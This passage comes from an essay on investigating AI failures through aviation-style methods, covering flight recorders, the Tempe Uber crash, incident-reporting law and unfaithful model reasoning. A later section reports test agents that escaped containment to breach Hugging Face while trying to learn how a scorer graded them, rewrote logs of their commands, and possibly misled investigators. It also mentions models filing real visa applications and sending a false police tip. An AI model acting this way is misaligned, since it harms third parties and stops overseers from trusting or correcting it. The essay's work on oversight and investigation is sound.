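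The methods are more useful together. In the case of the car that failed to brake for a cyclist at dusk, a probe could show whether the activations contained the cyclist's position. If they did not, the investigator can examine the cameras and the early layers. If they did, the investigator can patch in activations from a daylight version of the scene, one layer at a time, and see which layers restore the braking. If several explanations remain, the investigator can design an experiment to distinguish between them.

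### Written reasoning as a cockpit voice recording

Some driving networks write out their reasoning before they produce a path, but they may not use that reasoning to produce it. An investigator would naturally read the text as the counterpart of the cockpit voice recording, since it is in plain language and dates from the moment of the decision.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) compared driving models trained with and without written reasoning. Leaving out the reasoning changed the planning scores only slightly, while leaving out the car's own motion and its navigation instructions lowered them a lot. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) correctly objects that such comparisons involve separately trained models, so they cannot show whether a particular model's path depends on the content of its reasoning. To test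 that, the paper edits the reasoning and checks whether the path changes to match. It also removes an important object from the camera picture and checks whether the reasoning and the path change together.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) used a similar approach, deleting or replacing the reasoning while the model ran. In the two specialised driving models it tested, the path stayed nearly the same as long as the images and the car's recent motion were available. The paper concludes that these models produce the reasoning alongside the path and do not use it to steer the car. In general-purpose models, the paths deteriorated sharply when the reasoning was missing but did not faithfully follow replacement reasoning either, so a model can evidently need some text there without acting on its meaning.

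Outside driving, Anthropic's researchers measured in 2025 how often a language model's reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and selected the cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning failed to mention the hint in about 75% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's in about 61%. Both models are old now, but newer ones are not necessarily better in this respect. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that monitorability, roughly how much an overseer can learn about a model's behaviour from its reasoning, had fallen in its newest model.

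Pilots' words can mislead too, as the exchange about the fuel switches on Air India 171 shows. But an investigator can edit a network's written reasoning and rerun the network, whereas nobody can change what a captain said and fly the approach again. If the car's path changes to match the edit, the text is good evidence for why the car did what it did; otherwise, it is closer to a commentary.

### The comparison with pilots

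Investigators cannot read a pilot's brain, so they explain pilots' errors from what the instruments showed, what the crew had practised, how busy they were and how other crews had reacted to the same warning. The BEA did this for Air France 447, and its investigation was useful even though it left several possible explanations for why the pilot kept pulling the nose up. It would be odd to demand a complete account of a network's activations when an equivalent account of a person's brain is impossible.

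A network is also much easier to experiment on than a pilot. An investigator can take the dusk scene, brighten it, replace the bicycle with a motorcycle or turn the road slightly, and see which changes make the car brake. Ten such changes, each either made or not, give 1,024 combinations, which a network making five decisions per second can process in under three and a half minutes. If the car failed to brake in nearly every version with poor light and in almost none with good light, the investigator would have a firmer finding than any the BEA could have reached about the pilot, without examining any activations.

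Some of the best findings on driving networks come from changing the input and observing how the driving changes. When Gagvani and colleagues changed a green light to red in one picture, the planned path changed from driving on to a full stop. Jeon and colleagues removed other vehicles at random from simulated traffic, which should have made driving easier. The networks drove worse, so they had partly been relying on vehicles that should not have mattered.

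But investigators have to choose what to vary, and that is much easier with a pilot. They know from their own experience what surprise and overload do to people, and they can ask other pilots or put them in a simulator. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) cites the view that AI systems make decisions in an inherently different way from humans. A robot arm described by Grant and colleagues gives this view some support. It could put a can of soup in a basket, but when they moved the basket five centimetres, it put the soup on the floor. If a person had done this, an investigator would ask about eyesight or attention. According to Grant and colleagues, the arm was repeating a movement towards a fixed place, an explanation few people would think of first.

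Testing twenty possible changes in every combination would take about 58 hours, and the change that mattered might not be among them. Activations can narrow the search. If a probe detects the cyclist in the early layers but not in the later ones, there is little point in testing the camera. Edited pictures are also imperfect, as Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge. Brightening a scene can also change its colours and shadows, and the network may be responding to those.

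The comparison is weakest for preventing the next crash. A pilot who learns to recognise a stall in a simulator will probably recognise one in different flying conditions, because people generalise in ways that instructors understand. A network retrained on cyclists at dusk may still miss a pedestrian at dusk. Rerunning the old network shows which of the tested cases it fails on, but not how far the fault extends. To find that out, investigators would need to know what the network had learned, and current methods for reading activations reveal only parts of it.

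Investigators also need the network itself to rerun it thousands of times. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that an outside regulator may have only the inputs and outputs, and may have to build an imitation of the network from them. Investigators can rerun the imitation freely, but it may not make the same mistakes that caused the crash.

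## Which quantities a recorder for a learned controller should store

On 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test vehicle hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software worked in separate stages that passed labelled results to one another, and investigators explained the failure by tracing it through the recorded results, without examining any activations.

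### The Tempe crash

The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 45 mph on a test route at night, with a human operator in the driver's seat. It sensed its surroundings with cameras, radar and *lidar*, which measures distances with laser light. The software detected an object, labelled it as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", predicted where it would go, and planned the car's motion around it. The NTSB reconstructed this timeline from the recorded data.

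| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
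| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never labelled her as a pedestrian. Each label came with an assumption about where the object was going. The software normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along it, but it gave an "other" object no goal and so treated it as stationary. It also used the object's earlier positions to predict its path, but discarded them whenever the label changed. It then had to start again, because it takes at least two positions to work out a speed and direction.

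The lost history was probably only part of the explanation. The system kept the bicycle label from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, long enough to collect new positions, yet it still predicted a path along the next lane. The assumption that bicycles follow their lane seems to have outweighed the signs that this one was moving sideways. The NTSB also found that the design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

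The software finally predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had capped the car's automatic braking at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³, and avoiding the woman would have required exceeding those limits. In such an emergency the software delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this feature, called *action suppression*, because it feared violent braking for false alarms. The software alerted the operator only when that second ended, and it then planned only a gradual slowdown because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, had been looking down until about a second before impact. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit the woman.

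The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the suppression mattered. If the car had begun to brake 1.2 seconds before impact, within its limits, it would have lost about ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 m/s, or 8 mph, and hit her at roughly 35 mph. The earlier predictions were the bigger failure, because they used up the four seconds when ordinary braking could have worked.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and it removed the action suppression. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company then ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. Uber reported that the new version labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. This is Uber's own result. The new version also contained other changes, so the test cannot show which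 change made the difference. Uber could run the test only because the car had stored its sensor data.

The labels do not show why the software kept switching between them. Uber could repair the prediction stage without knowing why, much as Airbus did not need to find what triggered the false readings on Qantas 72.

### The same crash with a single network

Now suppose that Uber had used an *end-to-end* network, which turns sensor data directly into steering and braking commands. A recorder could have stored the sensor data, the commands and the car's motion. Investigators would have known that the lidar had picked up the woman and that the network had not braked for her. At least four explanations would have been left:

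- The network did not distinguish her from the background.
- It represented her as something that would stay where it was.
- It represented her as a cyclist who would stay in the next lane.
- It represented the coming collision, but training had made it reluctant to brake hard.

All four explanations predict the same commands, so investigators need other data to choose between them. The labels and paths recorded from the real car show that the second and third explanations alternated for about four seconds and were followed by a rule that worked much like the fourth.

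The choice matters because each explanation calls for a different repair. With an end-to-end network, investigators would have to replay the crash and vary it, for example by removing the bicycle from the sensor data or adding a crosswalk. If the car then braked for the woman without her bicycle, that would be a useful finding, but investigators would have had to think of that test. But this flaw could not have occurred in the same form in an end-to-end network, because it has no line of code that discards an object's history.

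### Existing proposals

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, researchers in Bristol and Oxford, argued in 2017 that robots should carry an equivalent of the flight data recorder, which they called an *ethical black box*. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, developed the idea into a draft standard for robots that work among people. The recorder receives data from the robot but sends nothing back, so it cannot disturb the robot's operation. Once it is full, it overwrites the oldest records. Its fields include:

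- the position demanded of each motor and the position it actually reached;
- readings from touch, infrared, motion and temperature sensors;
- camera frames and sound clips;
- commands from the user and the robot's replies;
- a code for the robot's next action, with a reason if there is one.

Storing both the demand and the actual position is a good choice because a jammed motor then shows up as a difference between the two. The 737 investigators had neither value for the rudder. But the draft makes every field in this list optional. The only required contents of a robot record are times, a date, the record's size and a checksum for detecting damaged data. The law fixes the meaning of the data on a flight data recorder, but a robot's manufacturer or operator decides what each action code means, so investigators would need a separate key for each model.

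The suggested sampling intervals are two seconds for motors and short-range sensors, and ten seconds or more for cameras. These intervals may suit a slow indoor robot but would have been far too long at Tempe. A reading every two seconds would have recorded only two or three of the label's values. The woman is visible in the car's video for about two seconds, so a camera frame every ten seconds would have had a one in five chance of including her.

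The draft standard also has no dedicated field for what the robot has recognised around it. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary accident in which an elderly woman falls and a care robot wanders around instead of calling for help. Investigators could learn from the action code which action the robot selected, but they might not learn whether it missed the fall or detected it and failed to call. A manufacturer could record what the robot recognised in the field for reasons or in a field of its own, but it isn't required to.

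The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, concentrates on whether a network is operating under conditions it can handle. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from 2024, asks designers to provide a measure of confidence in the network's output and three automatic checks:

- whether the inputs fall within the *operational design domain*, the range of conditions for which the system is approved;
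- whether the outputs stay within the expected performance limits;
- whether the confidence is high enough.

The recorder should store the results of all three checks. EASA wants such data for other purposes as well as crash investigation. Airlines could use them in flight data monitoring, and developers could use them to look for unexpected behaviour in daily operation.

These results have defined meanings and take up little space. They help investigators judge how far to trust the network, but don't show how it interpreted the scene. At Tempe, the car would have passed a simple check of operating conditions, because it was on a mapped route, on a dry road and within its speed limit. EASA's version also covers the statistical distribution of inputs, so it might have flagged someone pushing a bicycle across the road as unusual. A low confidence value would have been more informative if it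 had reflected the repeated changes of label.

Issue 02 covers systems that assist people or work with them. EASA (2026) has since proposed an Issue 03 that extends the guidance to operations where the human user may not be present. Comments are due by 12 August 2026. The concept paper is guidance, but binding rules may follow. EASA published a proposal for detailed specifications on 10 November 2025 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). EASA presents that proposal as its response to the part of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act that contains Article 12, on record-keeping.

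Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to support automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. Dehghantanha and Homayoun summarise this as requiring records good enough to identify risky situations and reconstruct how the system functioned. For most systems the article does not list which quantities to record, and it sets no ranges, accuracies or sampling rates. CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard *prEN 18229-1* (2026) has a chapter on record-keeping that covers what counts as an event.

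The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act leaves the requirements for aircraft and cars to the existing aviation and vehicle rules, so a driverless car does not have to meet Article 12 directly on either date.

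### Which evidence disappears first

Dehghantanha and Homayoun list 12 kinds of evidence for investigating AI systems, from training data to network traffic, mainly with language models in mind. Their running example is a financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. They also rank the evidence by *order of volatility*, so that investigators can first collect what will disappear soonest. The right-hand column below gives a rough equivalent for a vehicle.

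| Order | Evidence in their list | Equivalent in a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chip memory, including activations | The same |
| 2 | The complete text given to the model | The network's exact input |
| 3 | Messages and tool calls in transit | Signals to and from sensors and brakes |
| 4 | The host computer's working memory | The tracking history of nearby objects |
| 5 | Logs | Recorded labels, plans and commands |
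| 6 | Documents the model can search | Stored maps |
| 7 | Saved records of an agent's actions, and its memory | Anything the controller keeps between journeys |
| 8 | Weights | The same |
| 9 | Training data and its history | The same |

They point out that the evidence at the top often survives only if somebody set up recording before the incident. The evidence at the bottom lasts, but it usually stays with the developer, where the people who first notice the harm can't get it.

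Engineers can also use the order of volatility to help decide what a recorder should store. Weights and training data can stay in an archive on the ground, along with a copy of each map. The first four kinds need attention while the vehicle is moving, but not all of them need recording. Activations disappear first, but investigators can recompute them if exact replay works. They cannot recompute the network's input, because the scene in front of the camera is gone. The input should therefore take priority over the activations on the recorder, even though it disappears second.

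### A list in three tiers

The proposals overlap only partly. The ethical black box covers sensors and motors, EASA's checks cover reliability, and the forensic list includes the weights and the exact input. A recorder for a learned controller needs parts of all three, plus the kind of labels investigators used to explain the Tempe crash. These quantities can be ordered by how much investigators must know about each one before they can use it.

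| Tier | What to store | Example data rate |
|---|---|---|
| Replay data | The network's exact inputs, a fingerprint of its weights, its memory at intervals, random seeds, hardware and software versions, and the final commands | 1.47 megabytes per second |
| Named intermediate outputs | Labels, positions and predicted paths of objects; the car's plan; confidence and check results; any rule that delayed or overrode a command; who or what was in control | 100 kilobytes per second |
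| Tested internal signals | A few quantities read from activations, each with a meaning that engineers have checked by experiment | 200 bytes per second |

The first figure is the input rate of the large transformer in the earlier example. The second is based on an assumed 100 objects, each updated ten times a second with 100 bytes for its label, motion and predicted path. The third is based on an assumed 20 signals of 2 bytes each at five decisions per second. Over 25 hours, these rates produce about 132 gigabytes, 9 gigabytes and 18 megabytes respectively.

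A car with many cameras can produce far more input than that. If each of the Tempe car's 11 cameras delivered ten pictures a second, with 2 million pixels per picture and 3 bytes per pixel, together they would produce 660 megabytes per second, or 59 terabytes in 25 hours. But a car's recorder doesn't need to keep 25 hours of data, as an airliner's does. Ten minutes would take about 400 gigabytes, and less if the car compressed the pictures before giving them to the network.

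The second tier is useful even though an exact replay would reproduce all its labels and paths, because replay depends on several conditions, including working hardware of the right type. Stored labels can also be read without the manufacturer's help, at least if a standard fixes their format, and they let investigators check the replay at each stage, not just at the final command.

Some values in this tier change quickly. At Tempe, the prediction that the bicycle was stationary lasted only a tenth of a second. A recorder that stores every change as it happens would catch such brief values without storing thousands of identical ones. It should also store the complete set of values at regular intervals, so that one lost entry does not make all the later ones unreadable.

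"Who or what was in control" covers automatic systems as well as people. The Volvo's own emergency braking system was inactive at Tempe because Uber's software switched it off whenever that software was driving. In a Volvo simulation that assumed ideal sensors, the system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Investigators who did not know the system was off would look for a fault in it.

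A second source that the controller's developer did not build also helps. The Volvo's standard modules stored 8 to 15 seconds of data around the impact. The NTSB compared the car's motion in that data with the motion in Uber's data and found that the two agreed. The modules could not confirm the labels, which existed only in Uber's data.

A signal should enter the third tier only after it passes two tests. Its readings must be correct in cases that were not used to select it, and changing it must shift the network's output in the direction its name implies. The second test would exclude the robot feature whose effect was the opposite of what its name implied. Engineers would have to repeat both tests after every retraining, since the same activation may no longer represent the same thing.

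Investigators could also calculate these signals after a crash if they can replay it, but storing them commits the company to its measurements before a crash. A company that chooses its probes afterwards could try 50 and present the one that makes its network look best.

### How the tiers work on each design

On a modular system like the one at Tempe, investigators can explain most of a failure from the named outputs. Replay data would also let them test a repair. They could rerun the old software with only the tracking history restored, then with only the assumption about bicycles changed, and learn how much each had contributed. Internal signals would help mainly inside the labelling stage, if a network did the labelling. A probe might show whether the network's activations contained information about the woman's sideways motion while the label kept changing.

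For an end-to-end network, replay data are by far the most useful tier. They let investigators vary the scene and examine any activation, while without them investigators would have little more than a video and a record of the commands. The second tier holds little beyond who was in control and the results of any separate checks, so investigators have to use the third tier in place of the labels available at Tempe. The third tier is less dependable than those labels because a probe can find information that the network never used.

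Most entries in Singapore's version of the ICAO table apply only if the aircraft already uses a source of that information. A rule for learned controllers with the same condition would exempt an end-to-end network from recording object labels, because it has none. The design that is hardest to investigate would then have to record the fewest quantities.

A regulator could instead require every controller to report a few things, such as the position and expected path of nearby road users. The developer of an end-to-end network would have to train an extra output to report them. This output would be useful but weaker evidence than the labels at Tempe, which Uber's planning software used, because it may have no influence on the steering. The written reasoning of some driving models has the same weakness. The record should therefore show whether the controller used each value or only reported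 it.

Forcing the network to steer by its labels would remove that doubt but bring back the weakness of the Tempe design. Anything the labels cannot express, such as a person pushing a bicycle, gets lost between stages. Such a rule would be hard to justify if it made investigations clearer but led to more crashes.

### Revising the list

The most serious objection to the third tier is that nobody knows in advance which internal signals will matter. Engineers could choose 20 good ones and find after the first crash that they needed a different one. The usual reply is that aviation had the same problem. Its minimum list in 1994 left out rudder position, which regulators added after the 737 crashes.

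The reply is only partly convincing. Everybody knew what a rudder was, and recording its position meant fitting a sensor, but the quantity missing from a network's list may have no name until somebody discovers it. A rule that named particular activations would also go out of date with the next set of weights. Regulators could instead list concepts, such as "distance to the nearest pedestrian", and leave developers to find and test a new probe for each version, much as aviation rules specify roll attitude without naming the sensor. But this works only for concepts that somebody has thought of.

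If a recorder stores a network's inputs and the company keeps the weights, investigators can replay the network years later and compute an internal signal that nobody knew about on the day of the crash. They can also look for that signal in older recordings of near misses. Aviation has no equivalent of replay, so the NTSB could never go back and measure the force on USAir 427's pedals. With replay, choosing the right inputs to record matters more than choosing the right internal signals, because investigators cannot recover a camera image that the recorder failed to store.

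Lists of what to record will still need revision, and the full set of label scores is an early candidate for addition after the Tempe crash. A labelling network normally scores every possible label but passes on only the highest-scoring one. Storing all the scores would take a few more bytes per object, and would have let investigators see whether "pedestrian" was a close second for five seconds or never scored near the top.

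## Who investigates when an AI system causes harm

After an air accident, Annex 13 gives a state authority the right to examine the recorders. When an AI system causes harm, its developer usually holds the records and decides who else may see them, so even complete records may be unavailable to outside investigators.

Transport safety bodies already cover some cases. The NTSB investigates air accidents and selected road crashes, including the one in Tempe. It could also investigate if a car controlled by an end-to-end network killed somebody. But many AI systems run in data centres and damage other people's computers, and no comparable authority exists for them.

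### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit software flaws. The models worked as *agents*, programs that carry out long tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser or a command line. OpenAI meant to keep the agents in an isolated test environment, but some got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where companies and researchers publish AI models and data.

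Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI, the developer, writes in its technical report that it detected suspicious activity three days later, on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face on the 20th and told the public on the 21st.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff traced it to a test but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline, kept its storage and closed the gaps it knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, a day before the events that led to the breach. The company accepts that some of these warnings could have triggered an earlier response. In aviation, an event like the one on 5 July could by itself bring in outside investigators, because Annex 13 also covers serious incidents, in which an accident was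 likely but did not happen.

After the breach, OpenAI ran its own investigation and brought in advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check the main findings. It also asked METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to examine how the agents had behaved. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the outside organisations' report was 91. Both appeared on 26 August, six weeks after the breach. Final reports on air accidents take much longer.

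The outside report is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which Redwood also published. It sets out the terms of the work in unusual detail, so it is easy to compare with Annex 13.

| Condition | Air accident under Annex 13 | Outside investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The state has a duty to investigate | OpenAI invited the investigators |
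| Scope | The authority decides | Seven questions agreed with OpenAI, for dates that OpenAI set |
| Access | Unrestricted | The records and staff that OpenAI made available |
| Publication | The authority publishes its findings | METR published, and OpenAI could remove non-public information |
| Recommendations | Recipients reply within 90 days | OpenAI's planned remedies lay outside the scope |

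The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. Their need for future invitations is probably a greater threat to their independence. METR acknowledges that it knew its report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for the disclosure. An aviation authority does not face this pressure, because airlines cannot decline an investigation.

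OpenAI first offered the investigators two days on its premises and about 285 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and written reasoning. It had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a much broader set. They eventually had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and they substantially revised their report. OpenAI was generous, but if it had refused, the investigators would have had to publish the narrower version.

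The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The main motive seems to have been to learn how an automated scorer graded the test. Because of a fault in the test, many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, which gave them reason to look for ways to cheat.

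The investigators could not rerun any of the decisions, which ruled out the experiments that make a network easier to investigate than a pilot. About 95% of the agents in the attack used an internal model that OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

In at least 7% of the transcripts, an agent had replaced the record of the command it ran with a different command. Every case METR found was a small experiment and easy to spot. But agents gained further access to OpenAI's systems after 13 July, so METR could not rule out later changes to the logs. An autopilot cannot edit the flight data recorder, and an agent's recorder needs the same protection. A one-way connection, as in the proposed ethical black box for robots, would provide some of that protection.

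Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. The model made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. The NTSB checked Boeing's work, and an authority investigating AI could likewise check a model's analysis by repeating it with another developer's model.

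Three large questions were out of scope: how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's remedies would work. They resemble the questions about MCAS that investigators could answer only from Boeing's design documents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough inquiry would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, searches of the training data and the ability to run every model involved. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, wants "NTSB-level access" and editorial independence, required by law if companies will not agree. The commenter is harsh on OpenAI, which went further than it had to, but is right about the law, because a company with more to hide would have less reason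 to invite investigators.

### What the law requires

Most of the existing rules tell developers to report an incident and leave the search for its cause to them.

| Rules | What they cover | Who looks for the cause |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | "Critical safety incidents" with the most advanced models | The laws do not specify |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents with the most capable general-purpose models | The developer |
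| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk systems | The provider of the system |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Incidents with authorised self-driving vehicles | Government inspectors |
| US federal practices of October 2026 (voluntary) | Agents that act outside their limits in training or testing | The developer |

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the three state laws define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's law takes effect in January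 2027.

In July, Arnold and Llerena doubted that the Hugging Face breach met all of these conditions, partly because nobody had yet reported whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR's discovery of falsified transcripts later gave some evidence that they had. California officials nevertheless said the incident fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The definition gets the order wrong by requiring a developer to establish whether its model was deceptive before it knows whether to report, when reports are supposed to help officials find that out.

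Even when an incident qualifies for reporting, the required report provides little information. California asks for the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether the model was in internal use, and a "short and plain" description, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) notes that the state laws do not specify what investigation follows a report or what evidence a developer must keep. Illinois also requires an annual independent audit, but an auditor may arrive months after an incident, after short-lived evidence is gone.

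Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the national authority, normally within 15 days, and to investigate it. Until the provider has informed the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes. This restriction is the closest European counterpart to the protection of aircraft wreckage.

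This limit addresses a real danger, since a company can retrain a faulty network within days. But it requires the provider only to give notice, not to obtain consent. Because a network can be copied, unlike a wrecked aircraft, a duty to keep an untouched copy of the weights and records would protect the evidence better and still let the company repair the system at once. Article 73 also leaves the investigation to the company that built the system, and it does not apply directly to cars and aircraft.

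OpenAI's models instead come under Article 55, which requires reports of serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. OpenAI did notify the EU about the Hugging Face incident, though LawAI shows that it was uncertain whether OpenAI had to. The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" here seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines are not binding.

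It was also unclear whether the Act covered the incident, because it applies to models on the EU market and OpenAI never intended to release the internal model behind most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol came out on 9 July, while the incident was under way. LawAI argues for a broad reading of the Act that would cover such cases. It also notes that OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages.

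Britain has taken more from aviation. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who investigate incidents involving authorised self-driving vehicles and have powers to enter premises and obtain evidence. Their purpose is to reduce future risk, not to establish blame or liability. Their independence is weak because the transport secretary both appoints them and authorises the vehicles, the same flaw as in India's arrangement. Their remit is also limited to vehicles, so they could not examine a breach like the one at Hugging Face.

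### Federal steps in the United States since October 2026

The US government began building a reporting system in October 2026. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI) told developers to disclose incidents immediately (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It warned that "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process.

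On 16 October 2026, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of ten voluntary practices. It defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator imposed, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed.

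National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that the practices cover near misses but exclude actions directed by an attacker, for example through instructions planted in a document the agent reads. This trigger is much better than the one in the state laws because it depends on events a company can observe. It would also have covered the server that OpenAI's agents took over before they reached Hugging Face.

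Under the practices Hoefer describes, a developer should respond to an incident by preserving evidence, reconstructing the agents' actions, keeping tamper-resistant logs, analysing the root cause and writing a report. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may also revise its logging guidance to cover forensic evidence. These measures are sensible but voluntary, and the developer still investigates itself.

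The practices recommend independent external auditors. Companies that signed a White House accord in September have promised to hire such auditors by the end of 2026, and they want an independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). But a company that chooses its own auditor can also replace it. *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026) describes the Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July that would make incident reporting and independent evaluation compulsory.

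A duty to report immediately does not help with an incident that nobody has noticed. In July, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the police in early October, according to Hoefer. Another model being tested was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load. The model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. A plane crash is hard to overlook, so aviation law has little need to regulate detection. LawAI wants California to require reasonable procedures for detecting AI incidents.

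### Proposals that borrow from aviation

In September 2026 GovAI, an AI policy institute, published seven recommendations by Zaheed Kara. Most of them have a counterpart in aviation.

| GovAI's recommendation | Nearest counterpart in aviation |
|---|---|
| Report near misses | Serious incidents under Annex 13 |
| Include training, testing and internal use | Investigations of crashes on test flights |
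| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases | The accident investigation authority |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Registration marks on aircraft |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | The list of recorded parameters |
| Try out legal protection for early, candid reports | Confidential reporting and protected witness statements |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | Safety recommendations |

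The last item goes further than aviation practice, which only requires the recipient of a recommendation to reply. A regulator should enforce the plans, so that investigators never have to judge a fix they ordered themselves.

GovAI leaves the details to legislators, and LawAI has drafted some of them for California, where an executive order calls for recommendations to amend the law. Under LawAI's draft, the state could compel records and testimony, direct a developer to investigate particular questions, examine systems with outside experts and publish the findings. Developers would have to preserve evidence of an incident for five years. These measures would fill much of the gap LaRoche describes, but a company can preserve only what it has recorded, so a rule about what to record is needed first.

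Companies also need to learn from each other's failures. According to LawAI, California's law does not let officials pass incident reports to other developers exposed to the same fault. The AI industry's proposed SAFE exchange, modeled on aviation's confidential reporting systems, would share such lessons. NASA runs the best-known of those systems and has collected reports from American pilots, controllers and mechanics since 1976. It removes the names before anyone else sees a report, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that the person reports within ten days.

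Part of that protection will be hard to reproduce. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so an anonymous report could come from almost any of them, but only a handful of companies run the most advanced models. If a report described a thousand agents escaping from a test, most readers in the industry could tell which company it came from. A confidential exchange also can't replace an investigation, because each company decides what to send and nobody checks its account of the cause.

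Winfield and colleagues proposed accident investigations for robots in 2020, years before any of these incidents. Like air and rail investigators, they would separate learning from blame and look for causes throughout an organisation, including in training, management and regulation. A narrower search often ends with the human operator, who is then blamed for a machine they did not fully control.

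Most aviation investigations are small. An airline's safety department, which is separate from the managers who run the flights, examines minor events and near misses within days or weeks. This suggests a workable division for AI. A separate team inside each developer could investigate the many small failures, and an outside authority could investigate the serious ones and read the teams' reports for patterns.

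Without such a system, little is known about robot accidents. Winfield and colleagues found only 43, 29 of them fatal, on the US workplace safety regulator's list since 1984. Another federal body counted 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. For accidents with robots in homes and shops, the researchers had mostly press reports. If a care robot failed to call for help, the family would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out why.

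### Objections to an independent investigator

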